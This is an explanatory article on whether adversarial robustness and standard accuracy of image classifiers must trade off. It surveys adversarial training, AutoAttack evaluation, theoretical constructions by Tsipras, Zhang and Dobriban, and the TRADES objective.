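# Are robustness to adversarial examples and accuracy fundamentally in tension?

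## What do robustness and accuracy measure, and what would make a conflict between them fundamental?

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Neural networks label ordinary pictures very accurately, but an attacker who knows the network can usually change the label by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. They can train networks to resist such changes, but the resistant networks usually make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Since about 2018, theorists and experimenters have disagreed over whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

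Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under every change an attacker is allowed to make. In a much-cited comparison from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained the same wide residual network (a deep network with shortcut connections between its layers) in two ways on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. After ordinary training, the network had a standard accuracy of 95.2% and a robust accuracy of 3.5% against an attacker who could shift each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. After training against such attacks, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. The second method therefore lowered standard accuracy by about 8 points and raised robust accuracy by about 42.

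Those numbers are now out of date. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 robust CIFAR-10 models under the same limit on the attacker. The most robust has 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The best standard classifier in the comparison reaches 99.5%, which leaves a gap of almost 6 points in standard accuracy.

### Standard error, robust error and the Bayes classifier

The simplest case has two classes, −1 and +1. The classifier computes a score for each input x and returns the sign of the score. The inputs with score zero form the decision boundary. With more classes, the boundary consists of the inputs where two labels tie for the top score. An adversary starts from an input x with correct label y and looks for an input x′ within distance ε of x to which the classifier assigns a label other than y. The distance ε is called the perturbation budget.

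Most of the literature measures that distance in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel value, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the adversary alter every pixel a little. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an ℓ2 budget lets the adversary concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it thinly over many. Budgets in the two distances are hard to compare by eye, so a figure for robust accuracy means little unless both the distance and the budget are given. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). If those values run from 0 to 1, changing every one by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

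For a classifier f, the two errors are probabilities over inputs and labels from the data distribution, as in Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*:

standard error: S(f) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ]

robust error: R(f) = Pr[ f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ within ε of x ]

Some authors compare f(x′) with the true label of x′ instead of with y. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) treats this as a separate notion of risk.

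Every input x is within ε of itself, so every ordinary mistake is also a robust mistake, and R(f) ≥ S(f). The two errors are equal when ε = 0. For larger ε, the difference R(f) − S(f) is the share of inputs that f labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary.

This inequality does not imply a conflict, because it compares two errors of the same classifier and allows both to be zero. A trade-off would mean that the classifiers with the lowest robust error have a higher standard error than some others. If anything, the inequality is encouraging, because a classifier with 1% robust error can have at most 1% standard error.

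The Bayes classifier, which gives each input its most probable label under the data distribution, has the lowest possible standard error. It still makes errors if some inputs could carry more than one label. It is defined without regard to robustness, so its decision boundary may run close to many inputs. Nobody knows the Bayes classifier for real photographs, so experimenters instead compare the accuracy of robust classifiers with that of the best standard classifier they can train.

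### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts the parameters θ of a network to lower the average of a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the network's output for x departs from the correct label. Adversarial training replaces each example with the worst version of it inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

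Here δ is the perturbation and E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network on the perturbed inputs.

For a large network the inner problem has many local maxima, and no practical method solves it exactly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the solution. Despite the name, it climbs the loss. It starts from a random point inside the budget and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction of steepest increase. It then moves every pixel value up or down by a fixed step α, according to the sign of the gradient. Any value that now differs by more than ε from its value in the original picture goes back to the limit; this is the projection. Then the procedure repeats:

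x(t+1) = Proj[ x(t) + α · sign ∇L(θ, x(t), y) ]

Mądry and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image in seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, both on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, and then trained the network on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary training examples.

Whether such a local search gets near the true maximum is an empirical question. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, but it cannot rule out rare, far worse perturbations that following gradients would not find.

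If the inner step of adversarial training finds only weak attacks, the network can be left defenceless against stronger ones. When Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) trained the wide network against a single-step gradient attack, its accuracy was 95.1% against that attack and 0.0% against PGD, which takes several steps. They report in the conference version of the paper that training with k steps of PGD takes k + 1 times as long as ordinary training, so seven steps take eight times as long.

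### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate

A successful attack on a picture proves that the classifier is not robust there, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is, because a better one might have succeeded. The share of pictures that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing the true figure is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method does it efficiently in general. The alternative is a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes them as "rigorous but often conservative".

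For years researchers tested their own defences with attacks of their own choosing, and many of the results did not last. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a fixed test, AutoAttack, that needs no tuning. It consists of four attacks, and a picture counts as robust only if it survives them all:

- two versions of PGD that set their own step size and climb different loss functions;
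- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's output scores and no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with deterministic outputs. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, and the drop was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. The robust accuracy of a published CIFAR-10 network of the Mądry type fell comparatively little, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

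These errors all overstate robustness. A weak attack makes a merely accurate classifier look robust too, which hides any conflict between the two. One CIFAR-10 defence in Croce and Hein's test had 92.82% standard accuracy and a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%. With those figures, it would have seemed in 2020 to nearly avoid the trade-off, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 26.93%. Even AutoAttack's figures are upper estimates, because it is only a set of attacks. Croce and colleagues use it for their public leaderboard, RobustBench, and also record any lower value that another attack achieves.

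### Datasets and budgets

Most of the evidence comes from five collections of labelled images. The budgets below assume pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Dataset | Contents | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in grey, 10 classes | ℓ∞ 0.3 |
| SVHN | Digits from photographs of house numbers, 10 classes | ℓ∞ 8/255 (about 0.031) |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs, 10 classes | ℓ∞ 8/255 or ℓ2 0.5 |
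| CIFAR-100 | Small colour photographs, 100 classes | ℓ∞ 8/255 or ℓ2 0.5 |
| ImageNet | Larger photographs, 1,000 classes | ℓ∞ 4/255 |

The budgets are conventions. The idea behind them is that no permitted change should alter what a picture truly shows.

The answer is trivial at the extremes of the adversary's budget. With a budget of zero, robust and standard accuracy are the same. Mądry and colleagues point out that with an ℓ∞ budget above 0.5, an adversary can turn any picture into a uniform grey one. The classifier must give that grey picture some label, so it can be robust on at most one class. A conflict is therefore guaranteed at some budget, and the dispute is about budgets small enough to leave the picture recognisable.

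### Four things that "there is a trade-off" can mean

The drop from 95.2% to 87.3% is a difference between two trained networks, and it could have several different explanations. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) listed possible reasons for a related problem, the vulnerability of all known classifiers: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) sorted explanations of the trade-off itself and added the possibility that the model is too simple. Together, these explanations give four claims.

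In one sense, a conflict is fundamental if no classifier does well on both measures. Whether this is so depends only on the data distribution, the perturbation budget and the definition of error, so more data, a larger network or a better algorithm would not remove the conflict. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a distribution of this sort and called the trade-off there "an inherent trait of the data distribution itself". Such a theorem establishes the conflict only for the distribution it covers, and applying it to photographs requires showing that they share the relevant property.

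A single classifier that is both robust and accurate would refute the claim for photographs, and Raghunathan and colleagues think human vision is an obvious candidate. The perturbations are designed to be too small for a person to notice, so human vision is both robust and accurate. Tsipras and colleagues had already replied that people score lower than the best networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. Human vision therefore shows that robustness is compatible with human-level accuracy, but leaves open whether it is compatible with 99.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

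A weaker claim is that no classifier in the hypothesis class does well on both. The hypothesis class is the set of functions the training method can choose from, such as all linear classifiers. A good classifier may exist, but the model is too simple to express it. Results from Mądry and colleagues fit this account. Adversarial training lowered the standard accuracy of their narrower CIFAR-10 network by about 13 points, compared with 8 for a network ten times as wide. Very small networks trained against PGD on MNIST gave every image the same label.

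The available samples may also be too few for any method to learn a good classifier, even if the distribution permits one and the network could express it. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 100% accuracy under attack on its training images but only 45.8% on test images. Evidently the network was flexible enough to fit the training set robustly, but what it learned did not generalize to new images. A shortage of data would produce this pattern, though the pattern does not prove that more data would close the gap.

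The mildest claim is that current training methods fail to find a robust and accurate classifier that the data and model would allow. Usually this describes only the state of the art, but a stronger version holds that no efficient method could ever succeed. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task that a simple linear rule solves when inputs are not adversarially perturbed, and for which a modest number of examples determines a robust classifier. Yet every algorithm in a broad family, including standard gradient-based training, needs exponentially many steps to find that classifier. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) likewise describes an exponential gap in running time between ordinary and robust learning.

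The conflict is fundamental in the full sense only if it holds for all classifiers, because only then do the two goals exclude each other. Bahmani (2024), in *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, uses the word in much this way, for a trade-off that every predictor faces even with unlimited access to the data distribution. A limit of the hypothesis class is fundamental for that class but disappears with a richer one. Shortages of data and faults of method are not fundamental, however long they last. Computational intractability is harder to classify. It could be permanent, but it would be a limit on learning, since an accurate and robust classifier would exist even though no efficient algorithm could find it.

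Much of the apparent disagreement in the literature comes from conflating these claims. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) concludes that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic", meaning that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on real images. That conclusion is compatible with networks losing accuracy when they are trained to be robust.

Even a fundamental conflict may be small. If the classifier that performs best under attack lost only a tenth of a percentage point of standard accuracy, the two goals would be in tension, but hardly anyone would care. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, prove a limit on the loss of accuracy for flexible classifiers. They measure accuracy by how much a classifier's decision regions differ from those of the Bayes classifier, and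 show that the loss is at most of order √ε, or of order ε when the Bayes classifier is regular enough.

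## Are there data distributions in which every robust classifier must lose accuracy?

Yes, theorists have constructed several such distributions, and the proof for the best known is only a few lines long. In these distributions, the classifier that is most accurate under attack makes more errors on unperturbed inputs than the Bayes classifier does, even with unlimited data and computation.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

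Tsipras and colleagues start with a label y that is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The input has d + 1 features:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y with probability 1 − p

x₂, …, x_(d+1) ~ N(ηy, 1), independently of one another

N(ηy, 1) is the normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. The probability p is at least 1/2, and η is a small number of order 1/√d.

If p = 0.95, a classifier that copies the first feature is right 95% of the time. Each of the other features barely predicts the label by itself. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of one of them matches the label 51.2% of the time.

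Averaging makes the weak features useful. The average of all d weak features still has mean ηy, but its variance is only 1/d. In the example, its standard deviation is 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. In general, a classifier that predicts the sign of this average has a standard accuracy of Φ(η√d), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This exceeds 99% whenever η is at least 3/√d. The averaging classifier therefore has higher standard accuracy than one that copies the strong feature, even though it ignores that feature.

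Suppose an adversary has an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06 in the example. It can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature, which moves their mean from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then have exactly the distribution of the opposite class, and the averaging classifier is wrong 99.87% of the time. The strong feature is −1 or +1, so a budget of 0.06 cannot change its sign. The change to each weak feature is tiny, but over 10,000 features the changes have a Euclidean length of 0.06 × 100 = 6, which equals the distance between the two classes' mean weak-feature vectors.

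A cleverer classifier might combine the strong and weak features in some way that resists the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none can do so without giving up accuracy:

**Theorem.** Any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) against an ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 2η or more.

To prove it, let a be the classifier's error rate on unmodified inputs whose strong feature disagrees with the label, and b its error rate on those whose strong feature agrees. Then

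standard error = pb + (1 − p)a.

Let the adversary subtract 2ηy from every weak feature and leave the strong one alone. Consider an input with label +1 and strong feature +1. After the attack, its weak features have the distribution of class −1, while its strong feature is still +1. An unmodified input of class −1 looks exactly like this when its strong feature disagrees with its label. The classifier cannot tell the two cases apart, so it answers +1 equally often in both. That answer is right for the attacked input and wrong for the unmodified one. Averaged over the two labels, then, the classifier is right on a share a of the attacked inputs whose strong feature agrees with the label. By the same reasoning it is right on a share b of those whose strong feature disagrees. So

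accuracy under this attack = pa + (1 − p)b.

Because p is at least 1/2, 1 − p is no larger than p²/(1 − p). Therefore

pa + (1 − p)b ≤ pa + [p²/(1 − p)]b = [p/(1 − p)] · [(1 − p)a + pb] ≤ δp/(1 − p).

The last step uses the assumption that the standard error is at most δ. Robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under this one attack, which completes the proof. The proof does not depend on what kind of function the classifier is or how it was trained.

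With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19:

| Standard accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy under the theorem |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 99% | 19% |

A classifier that copies the strong feature achieves the accuracies in the first row. Raising standard accuracy by one point from there lowers robust accuracy by at least 19 points.

The two formulas in the proof also give the size of the unavoidable loss. Standard accuracy plus accuracy under the attack equals 1 + (2p − 1)(a − b), which is at most 2p. Robust accuracy cannot exceed either one, so it is never above p, and a classifier that reaches p under attack has a standard accuracy of exactly p. In the example with 10,000 weak features, the most robust classifier has almost 5 points less standard accuracy than averaging, but its robust accuracy is 95% instead of nearly zero, a trade that most people expecting an attack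 would accept.

Tsipras and colleagues also worked out which classifier training would find for a linear support vector machine, which looks for a linear rule with a wide margin between the classes. They assumed unlimited data, p of at most 0.975 and η of at least 4/√d. Ordinary training gives over 99% standard accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy against a budget of 2η. Adversarial training gives no weight to the weak features, so standard and robust accuracy both equal p for any budget between 2η and 1. On this distribution, the loss of standard accuracy is a result of adversarial training working as intended.

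### Alternating stripes

In the Tsipras distribution, the features do not fully determine the label, so even the Bayes classifier makes a few mistakes. Zhang and colleagues showed that robustness and accuracy can conflict even when the features fully determine the label. In their example, the input is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This interval consists of stripes of width ε whose labels alternate between −1 and +1, starting with −1. The adversary can shift the input by up to ε.

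| Classifier | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0 | 1 |
| Constant classifier (always +1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Bayes classifier labels each point by its stripe and makes no errors on unmodified inputs. But every point is within ε of a neighbouring stripe, so an adversary can always change the classifier's prediction. A constant classifier is wrong on half the inputs, and its error rate stays the same under attack.

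No classifier has a robust error below 1/2. If the number of stripes is even, each point x in a −1 stripe has a partner x + ε in the +1 stripe to its right. The adversary can leave x where it is and move x + ε onto it, so whatever label the classifier gives at x is wrong for one of the two. At least half of all inputs are therefore vulnerable, and the best defence is no better than ignoring the input.

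The loss here is 50 points of standard accuracy, ten times the loss in the previous example. This example is also more contrived, because the classes must alternate at exactly the scale of the adversary's budget.

### Gaussian classes and the shifted threshold

In a more natural model, the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) works out the best robust classifiers for this case. In its basic model, inputs of class +1 have mean μ and inputs of class −1 have mean −μ. Every feature has independent noise of variance 1, and a share π of the inputs belongs to class +1.

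The Bayes classifier for this mixture is linear. It predicts +1 when

x · μ > q/2, where q = ln[(1 − π)/π].

The vector μ sets the direction of the rule, and q/2 sets its threshold. If the classes are equally common, q = 0 and the boundary runs halfway between the two means.

Against a linear rule, the best an ℓ2 adversary can do is to push every input a distance ε straight towards the boundary. The effect is the same as moving both class means closer to the boundary by ε. Finding the best robust rule is therefore an ordinary classification problem with a shorter mean vector, and the solution predicts +1 when

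x · μ(1 − ε/‖μ‖) > q/2,

provided that ε is smaller than ‖μ‖, the length of μ. A curved boundary would not help. Of all regions that contain a given share of a normal distribution, a half-space gains the least probability when its border moves outwards by ε. Dobriban and colleagues used this fact to show that for any classifier there is a linear one in the direction μ that is at least as good on both standard and robust error.

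When the classes are equally common, the two rules are identical and robustness costs nothing. When one class is rarer, the thresholds differ, and no classifier minimises both errors. Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with ‖μ‖ = 1, a budget of 0.5 and a positive class that makes up 20% of the inputs. Their formulas give these errors, with the threshold measured along the direction of μ:

| Rule | Threshold | Standard error | Robust error |
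|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard rule | 0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| Best robust rule | 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% |

The best robust rule moves the boundary into the rare class, because more inputs near the boundary come from the common class than from the rare one. Standard accuracy on the rare class falls from about 62% to 35%.

Suppose three classes have means that lie along a line. If the region assigned to the middle class is less than 2ε wide, the adversary can push every input in it across one of its two borders. Such a region adds nothing to robust accuracy and takes space from its neighbours. Among rules that divide the line into intervals, the best robust one therefore either gives the middle class a region more than 2ε wide or never predicts that class. A slight change in how common the classes are can switch the best rule from one to the other.

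### When the direction changes

Under ℓ∞ attacks, robustness and accuracy can conflict even when the classes are equally common. For the same Gaussian model, Dobriban and colleagues found that the best robust linear rule replaces μ with a "soft-thresholded" version, in which each coordinate moves towards zero by ε, or becomes zero if it is smaller than ε in size. If ε is 0.1, a mean of (1, 0.2, 0.05) becomes (0.9, 0.1, 0). The second coordinate shrinks by half and the first by only a tenth, so the rule points in a different direction from the best standard rule and has lower standard accuracy.

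This generalises the example of Tsipras and colleagues, in which a budget of 2η wipes out every feature with mean η. The direction stays the same only if all the non-zero coordinates of μ have the same absolute value and it exceeds ε. Dobriban and colleagues proved their ℓ∞ result for linear rules. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) proves that no non-linear classifier has higher robust accuracy, even when one class is more common.

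*Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) separates the two causes of lost accuracy for Gaussian classes with any shared covariance matrix (the table of the features' variances and correlations). A change in the classifier's direction lowers standard accuracy on both classes. Class imbalance also raises the error on the rarer class and lowers it on the more common one.

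Their version of the Tsipras example shows how large the second effect can be. It has 4 strong features with means of ±1 and 48 weak features with means of ±0.5, all with variance 1. The ℓ∞ budget is 0.75, and the negative class is about 7.4 times as common as the positive one. The best standard rule has an error below 0.1% on each class. The best robust rule also has an error below 0.1% on the common class, but it misclassifies half of the rare class. With equally common classes, the same formulas give the robust rule an error of only 2.3% on each, so most of the rare class's errors come from the imbalance. The robust rule's overall standard error is still only about 6%, because the rare class makes up just 12% of the inputs.

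Hu and colleagues found that some of these results don't hold for Cauchy distributions, in which extreme values are much more common than in normal ones. When the two Cauchy classes are equally common, the best classifier against an ℓ∞ adversary loses no standard accuracy. When one class is more common and their centres are far enough apart, robustness reduces the gap in accuracy between them.

Hu and colleagues tested the predictions on real images, using a linear classifier for MNIST and a small two-layer network for the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10. Adversarial training almost always lowered standard accuracy. On MNIST, it also widened the accuracy gap between the common and rare classes, and the effect grew with the imbalance. On CIFAR-10, it barely widened the gap once one class was five or ten times as common as the other, because the standard classifier already misclassified almost all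 of the rare class. Imbalance poorly explains the losses on the usual benchmark, the full CIFAR-10 dataset, because every class there has the same number of images.

### Unequal noise and linear transformers

Even with an ℓ2 adversary and equally common classes, the direction can change if some features are noisier than others. Kumano proved a sharp version of this for linear transformers in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (October 2026). A linear transformer is a simplified, easier-to-analyse version of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. Kumano's network trains on many classification tasks, and its parameters then stay fixed. For a new task, it reads a set of labelled, unperturbed examples and classifies a further input, which an adversary may have altered.

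In every task the two classes are equally common Gaussians with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ. The tasks differ only by a random rotation of the input space. The theorem covers a network trained adversarially on unlimited tasks, with unlimited examples of each. It gives the difference between the network's standard error and the lowest standard error possible:

- The difference is 0 if ε = 0 or r = 1.
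- It is a positive constant C if ε > 0 and r ≥ 2.

The constant is the same for every task. The number r counts the different noise levels among the directions that help to separate the classes. Formally, it is the number of distinct eigenvalues of Σ for which μ has a non-zero projection onto the corresponding eigenspace. If the features are independent and all of them have a non-zero mean, r is simply the number of different variances among them. (The theorem also assumes that the network has at least r layers and that the budget is too small to cancel the mean entirely.)

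When features are independent with means μᵢ and variances λᵢ, the best standard rule gives feature i the weight μᵢ/λᵢ, so it relies most on features with little noise. The best robust rule gives it the weight μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where τ is zero without an adversary and grows with the adversary's budget. If all the variances are equal, adding τ shrinks every weight by the same factor, which leaves the rule's direction and predictions unchanged. If two variances differ, the less noisy feature loses a larger share of its weight, and the rule's direction moves away from the one with the highest standard accuracy.

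Suppose two features both have a mean of 1, with variances of 1 and 0.25. The best standard rule weights them 1 to 4. For an ℓ2 budget of about 0.94, τ equals 1, and the best robust rule weights them 1 to 1.6. By Kumano's formulas, switching from the standard rule to the robust one raises the standard error from 1.3% to 2.1% and lowers the robust error from 31% to 26%.

Kumano points out that the rule for Gaussian classes was already known. The new result is that a network trained across many tasks ends up with the same trade-off, and that more tasks or examples cannot remove it. The theorem does not establish how large C is in practice. C depends on the budget, the means and the variances, and in the example it is less than one percentage point.

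Kumano also trained ordinary non-linear transformers with six layers to distinguish pairs of classes in real image datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, standard accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 74.6%, while robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. These losses are consistent with the theorem, but the theorem does not explain them because it assumes Gaussian inputs and a linear transformer.

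### What the constructions share

In all these distributions, the classes overlap or touch after the adversary's changes. Shifting the weak features by 2η makes them look like those of the other class. A change of size ε can move an input from one stripe into the next. Gaussian classes overlap even before an attack, because a normal distribution has no outer edge. Whenever the adversary can move two inputs with different labels to the same point, no classifier can be right on both under attack.

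Robustness and accuracy conflict only when the adversary changes which inputs it is best to get wrong. Overlap between classes is not enough. Equally common Gaussian classes with equal noise in every direction overlap, yet the same rule is best with and without an ℓ2 adversary. The striped example also has no conflict if the adversary's budget is at most a quarter of a stripe's width, because following the stripes is then the best defence too.

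This conflict cannot arise, however, if inputs of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, because some function then labels all of them correctly under every allowed change. The constructions therefore apply to photographs only if real image classes come within 2ε of each other, which critics of the trade-off deny. Dobriban and colleagues accept that Gaussian distributions are "in some sense specific" but consider them a good approximation to many datasets. They also say their results are not comparable with those for separated classes, because Gaussians are not separated and truncating them until they were would lead to a large test error.

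Tsipras and colleagues were fairly cautious about real data, writing that the accuracy loss seen in practice "may" be an inevitable consequence of the two goals. They acknowledged that their model implicitly assumes that no classifier is both robust and very accurate. To test how representative the model is, they trained linear classifiers to distinguish the digits 5 and 7 in MNIST. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored every pixel below a certain level of correlation. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels then produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did. Adding weaker pixels raised its standard accuracy but made it less robust.

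Their model predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from a linear classifier on two digits, and they note that some of the weak correlations could be accidents of a limited sample. They also suggest that even if a perfectly robust and accurate classifier exists for some benchmark, today's networks may owe part of their accuracy to brittle features, and robust training would then still make them less accurate. This claim is much easier to believe, but it is about how networks learn, and the theorem does not establish it.

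## How does TRADES split robust error, and what does its control parameter show?

Nobody can calculate the best robust classifier for photographs, as theorists can for Gaussian classes, so experimenters train a series of networks with increasing emphasis on robustness and record how much standard accuracy each one loses. The best-known method for this is TRADES (TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in the same 2019 paper as the striped distribution. A single number, 1/λ, sets the emphasis on robustness. TRADES is still a common baseline, for instance in *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training.

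### An identity that holds for every classifier

Zhang and colleagues call the difference between robust and standard error the boundary error. It is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Hence

robust error = standard error + boundary error

For the two wide CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues, the split is as follows:

| Training | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
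|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8% | 91.7% | 96.5% |
| Adversarial | 12.7% | 41.5% | 54.2% |

Adversarial training added about 8 points to the first term and took about 50 from the second.

The identity holds for every classifier, data distribution and budget, so it cannot by itself prove that robustness and accuracy conflict. A proof must also show that something about the data or the training forces standard error up when boundary error is reduced beyond some point, as happens in the striped distribution.

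### Surrogate losses and calibration

Zhang and colleagues wanted to minimise a weighted combination of the two errors, but gradient-based training cannot do this directly. An error count jumps when the network's score changes sign and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient gives no direction for improvement. Training therefore replaces the count with a smoother function, called a surrogate loss.

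With two classes, and with f(x) now standing for the score, y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is correct. A surrogate φ turns this value into a penalty. For example, the hinge loss, φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0), is zero for confident correct predictions and grows linearly as y·f(x) falls below 1.

A surrogate loss is useful only if minimising it also leads to the right labels, which classification calibration guarantees. It requires that, for any input whose two labels are not equally likely, the lowest expected loss attainable with a score of the wrong sign is strictly higher than the lowest attainable overall.

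Suppose an input has label +1 with probability 0.8. Under the hinge loss, the best score is 1, with an expected loss of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Among scores that are zero or negative, the best is 0, with an expected loss of 1. The difference is 0.6, and predicting −1 instead of +1 also raises the error rate by 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8. For the hinge loss, these two differences are equal at every probability, so excess error is never more than excess loss. Other calibrated losses need a function ψ to convert between the two. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ.

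Calibration concerns the minimum of the surrogate loss, which real training rarely reaches. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) points out that a related property, consistency, does not ensure that a classifier with a smaller surrogate loss has a smaller classification error.

### The upper bound and the sense in which it is tight

Let S* be the standard error of the Bayes classifier, S_φ(f) the average surrogate loss of f on unmodified inputs, and S_φ* the lowest possible value of that loss. The main theorem of Zhang and colleagues applies to any calibrated, non-negative loss with φ(0) ≥ 1, and to any classifier, data distribution and λ > 0:

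R(f) − S* ≤ ψ⁻¹( S_φ(f) − S_φ* ) + E[ max over x′ within ε of x of φ( f(x)·f(x′)/λ ) ]

The proof bounds the two parts of the identity separately. Calibration bounds the standard error, which gives the first term on the right. The bound on the boundary error uses the product f(x)·f(x′), which is negative exactly when the adversary has changed the prediction. In that case φ is at least 1, so the average of the worst-case φ is at least the share of inputs near the boundary. Dividing by λ doesn't change the sign of the product, so the bound holds for every λ.

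A second theorem shows that the bound is tight if φ approaches zero as its argument grows. For any excess error between 0 and 1, some choice of distribution, classifier and λ makes the two sides arbitrarily close. So no smaller bound of this form can hold for all distributions and classifiers.

Zhang and colleagues show that the bound is tight with an odd case, a distribution on two points and a classifier whose score is negative everywhere. In the example above, such a classifier might give every input a score of −0.001. It always predicts −1, although +1 has probability 0.8, so its excess error is 0.6. Its excess hinge loss is 0.6006, and a small enough λ makes the second term zero. The bound is almost exact, but the classifier never changes its answer and so has no boundary error. This kind of tightness therefore doesn't show how close the bound is for a trained network, or whether robustness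 and accuracy must trade off on photographs.

Zhang and colleagues also checked the bound on a network trained to tell 1s from 3s in MNIST. The two sides differed by less than 0.007 for four values of λ, which they took as evidence that the bound is tight. However, the network's robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the error it was meant to approximate.

### The training objective

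For more than two classes, TRADES minimises

E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unmodified picture. The second penalizes the difference between the predictions for the unmodified and the perturbed picture. In practice, as in *SORA*, researchers measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. A larger 1/λ puts more weight on stable predictions.

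For each batch of training pictures, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Add a tiny amount of random noise to each picture, with a standard deviation of 0.001 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.
2. Run PGD from there for a set number of steps (ten for CIFAR-10), climbing the penalty instead of the loss against the correct label.
3. Add the ordinary loss on the unmodified picture to 1/λ times the penalty, and adjust the network's parameters to reduce the total.

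The noise in step 1 is necessary because the penalty is zero, its lowest possible value, when the two pictures are identical. Its gradient there is also zero, so an attack that started at the original picture would never move.

Plain adversarial training has only one term, which fits the perturbed picture to the correct label. TRADES uses the label only for the unmodified picture and asks the perturbed one to match the network's own prediction. The difference matters when a network must choose between confidence on ordinary pictures and stability under attack. Take a task with two classes and two networks, A and B, that assign these probabilities to the correct label:

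| Network | Unmodified | Perturbed | Plain adversarial loss | TRADES loss, 1/λ = 1 | TRADES loss, 1/λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Plain adversarial training favours B, because only the perturbed picture counts. TRADES favours A at 1/λ = 1 and B at 1/λ = 6.

The TRADES objective is looser than the theorem that inspired it. Zhang and colleagues left out the conversion ψ⁻¹ for simplicity and relied on λ to roughly compensate. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes TRADES as only approximately calibrated because it approximates a divergence term.

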